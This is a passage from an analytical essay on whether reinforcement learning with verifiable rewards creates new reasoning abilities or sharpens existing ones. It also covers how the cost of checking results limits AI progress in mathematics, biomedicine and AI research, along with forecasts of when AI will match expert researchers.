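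The kind of checker matters too. In training, a program can compare the model's answer with a known one. An open problem has no known answer, so the model needs a checker that works without one, such as Lean.

### New abilities or old ones made reliable

Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it has. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better on a single try, but the originals overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

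Suppose, for example, that a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems before training, and afterward has a 60% chance of solving one and no chance of solving the other. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 5% to 30%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training picks out reasoning the original model could already produce. Some of that model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. So the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. The original model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 hard school problems. For AIME, they had only six clear cases to read, and the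 reasoning was valid in five.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in October 2026.

| Tries per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

They also had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90% of the gain in single-try accuracy. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%, and that part of the gain can hardly be a new ability.

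Other recent results support the same conclusion, with some qualifications. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterward, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 tries. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) reported that training raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries from 94.5% to 96.9%. They see this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before training. But training didn't lower the score, as it had for Yue's models, and a test on which the original model scores 94.5% leaves little room for new abilities to show.

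One reply is that the training was too short or used too few tries. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 tries will fail in 85% of cases, and the model will learn nothing from the problem. With 512 tries, this happens in 0.6% of cases. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of tries per problem from 16 to 512 for a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. The model began to improve again, so some apparent limits of the method were due to too little computation.

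In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into puzzles in a programming language they invented. On one family of puzzles, the model solved none in 128 tries. Ordinary training did nothing because there was no success to reward, so they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

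*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the best evidence for new abilities, because the researchers controlled everything their model had read. They trained it from scratch on strings of letters and rules for shortening them. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In each puzzle, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit on the harder puzzles, so the model needed shortcuts that its training text never contained, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

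At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the puzzles in 1,024 tries each. After training that rewarded only the right final letter, it could solve such puzzles within 16 tries. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. It correctly applied one of them in 7 of 9 test circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required it.

These shortcuts are recombination, since each joins rules the model had already learned. Models whose original training rarely included several shortening steps in a row never learned to use shortcuts reliably. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that training could extend a model's skill at chaining problems together, but only if the model had already been trained on some short chains. Sun and colleagues' models still did badly on problems that required a different kind of solution from those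 in training, and *OMEGA* (2025) reported scores near zero on most such problems in mathematics.

Agents that search for information may gain more from reinforcement learning (RL) than models that only reason. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model before and after RL training on questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. Given 64 tries per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

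Most of these experiments used small models and far less computing than the leading companies can afford, so they don't set a limit for the best systems. They suggest that the training mostly makes existing abilities reliable and sometimes builds new procedures from familiar steps. Even just making existing abilities reliable is a problem for the repetition argument, because a model that can occasionally solve a problem found in no text may, with a checker, solve it dependably without needing a new ability.

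### The price of a check

The number of tries depends on how long each check takes. The times in this table are rough and vary widely within each row.

| What needs checking | Time for one check | Main cost | What a pass leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Seconds to hours | Computing | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program | Seconds to minutes | Computing | Faults that the tests don't trigger |
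| Machine-learning experiment | Minutes to weeks | Specialized chips | Whether the gain survives in a larger model |
| Cell experiment | Days to weeks | Materials and staff or robots | Whether the effect is real, and whether it occurs in a living body |
| Clinical trial | Usually years | Often tens of millions of dollars | Rare or late side effects |

Experiments can also give wrong answers, which makes repeated tries less useful. Suppose 1% of a model's drug ideas are right, and a cell experiment detects 80% of real effects but also gives a false positive for 5% of the useless ideas. Among 256 ideas, the experiment will pick out about two that work and 13 that don't. Repeating it on those 15 leaves one or two real effects and, on average, fewer than one false one, but requires another round of laboratory work. Mathematicians don't need this second round because Lean almost never accepts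 a faulty proof.

Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draw the same contrast. In mathematics and program search, where checking costs almost nothing, systems that generate and score many candidates have improved on results that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative", so AI systems have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Robots can ease some of these limits, as in the Ginkgo project, but Google DeepMind notes that automated laboratories suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

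When each test is expensive, success depends more on starting with good ideas. Google DeepMind describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, chose two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the system's three did. Five drugs are far too few for a fair comparison, but the system can't have succeeded by checking hundreds of attempts.

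A survey published in September by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech gives some idea of how slow checking affects scientists. It included 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that they said AI saved them about seven hours a week. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

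The surveyed researchers came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they estimated their own savings. The growing backlog is still what we would expect if slow checking holds science back. It also fits the repetition argument, because the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, and a model that produces plausible but unoriginal ideas would lengthen the backlog just as much. About half of the respondents also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

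### A concept may take a century to prove its worth

Mathematics has a quick checker for proofs but none for concepts. In the June interview, Patel suggested that it could take a hundred years to find out whether a new concept was productive. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, agreed and gave the history of group theory, the study of symmetry, as an example.

Mathematicians had long known formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and wanted one for the fifth. In the 18th century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that finding one was related to how an expression changes when its letters trade places. Rearranging the four letters in ab + cd gives only three different values, which helps reduce an equation of the fourth degree to one of the third. To do the same for the fifth degree, Lagrange would have needed an expression in five letters that takes just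 three or four values, but no such expression exists.

Lagrange's idea didn't solve the problem, so a checker that rewarded only solutions would not have rewarded it. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois then developed the idea about symmetry much further, but the French academy rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Joseph Liouville saw their value and published them in 1846, 14 years after Galois died, and Camille Jordan wrote something like the modern theory in 1870. In the 20th century, physicists used the theory to predict quarks.

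Differences in how easily results can be checked could explain why the October proofs contained new constructions but no new foundational theory. Companies can reward a model for proving a theorem, but not yet for a definition that will be useful in 2126. We would expect the same gap if AI succeeds because problems repeat, since new concepts don't appear in existing text, so the gap doesn't favor either explanation. Sanderson suggests rewarding a model for needing fewer concepts to prove a theorem. If that produced good new concepts, it would show that the missing reward had been the obstacle.

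### AI research as a test case

AI research is an experimental science whose results can be checked quickly. Nobody can work out from existing texts whether a new training method will help, so somebody has to try it. The experiment runs on a computer, often takes only hours, and gives a numerical result. AI should therefore do well at this research if it mainly needs quick checks, but poorly if it needs existing answers.

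Patel described one small version, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents edit a short program that trains a language model and keep any change that speeds up training. Eric Jang tried something similar with a program that plays Go. He found that agents were good at running an experiment and following one path but bad at abandoning dead ends.

The evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI company, is harder to judge. In May, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, criticized Anthropic's evidence about AI's contribution to the company's research, which included a survey with a small sample and questionable framing. Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice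 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

This favors the checking explanation, though not decisively. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The estimate also doesn't show what the AI contributed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck, though this is his personal view and some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If researchers spend half their time coding and can't speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double their output. A doubling might therefore come from AI that writes familiar kinds of code while people choose the experiments.

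In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, Patel writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, he now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

If AI advanced in mathematics because answers could be checked quickly, it is reasonable to expect similar progress in AI research. Expecting it in every field by 2030 is harder to justify, since a clinical trial that begins in 2028 may not be over by then. AI could match experts' judgment without waiting for the trial, but companies would have trouble training that judgment, or even measuring it, without results.

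The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a broader goal than matching the best AI researchers, so the two dates are not directly comparable.

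### Where the explanations disagree

In the formula for repeated tries, familiarity raises p, the chance that one try works, and cheap checking raises k, the number of tries people can make. When p × k is small, the chance of success is roughly p × k. If p is one in a million, a laboratory that can test 50 ideas has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, while a system with a free and reliable checker can reach an even chance with about 700,000 independent tries.

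The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar problems that are easy to check. The checking explanation fits the evidence on these problems better, because the best agents learned to program in languages they had hardly seen, and AI has proved conjectures that had no written solution. But p still matters, because smaller models with the same checker as the larger one proved none of the Erdős statements.

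The two explanations also differ on familiar problems that are slow to check, and the evidence is mixed. Agents ranked LabBench's experiments badly even though textbooks are full of the relevant advice, which fits the checking explanation. AlphaFold2 fits the repetition explanation, because it succeeded in a field where one check can take years. The checking explanation could also account for AlphaFold2, since biologists had already done the checks and the Protein Data Bank supplied the right answers for training. But those answers can take the place of checks on a new protein only because protein shapes recur.

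Overall, checking explains the successes in code and mathematics better than repetition does, but repetition is the better explanation for the success with proteins. Automated laboratories could provide a clearer test. If robots made experiments cheap in a little-studied area of biology and agents soon did well there, that would be strong evidence that unfamiliarity had not been the main obstacle.
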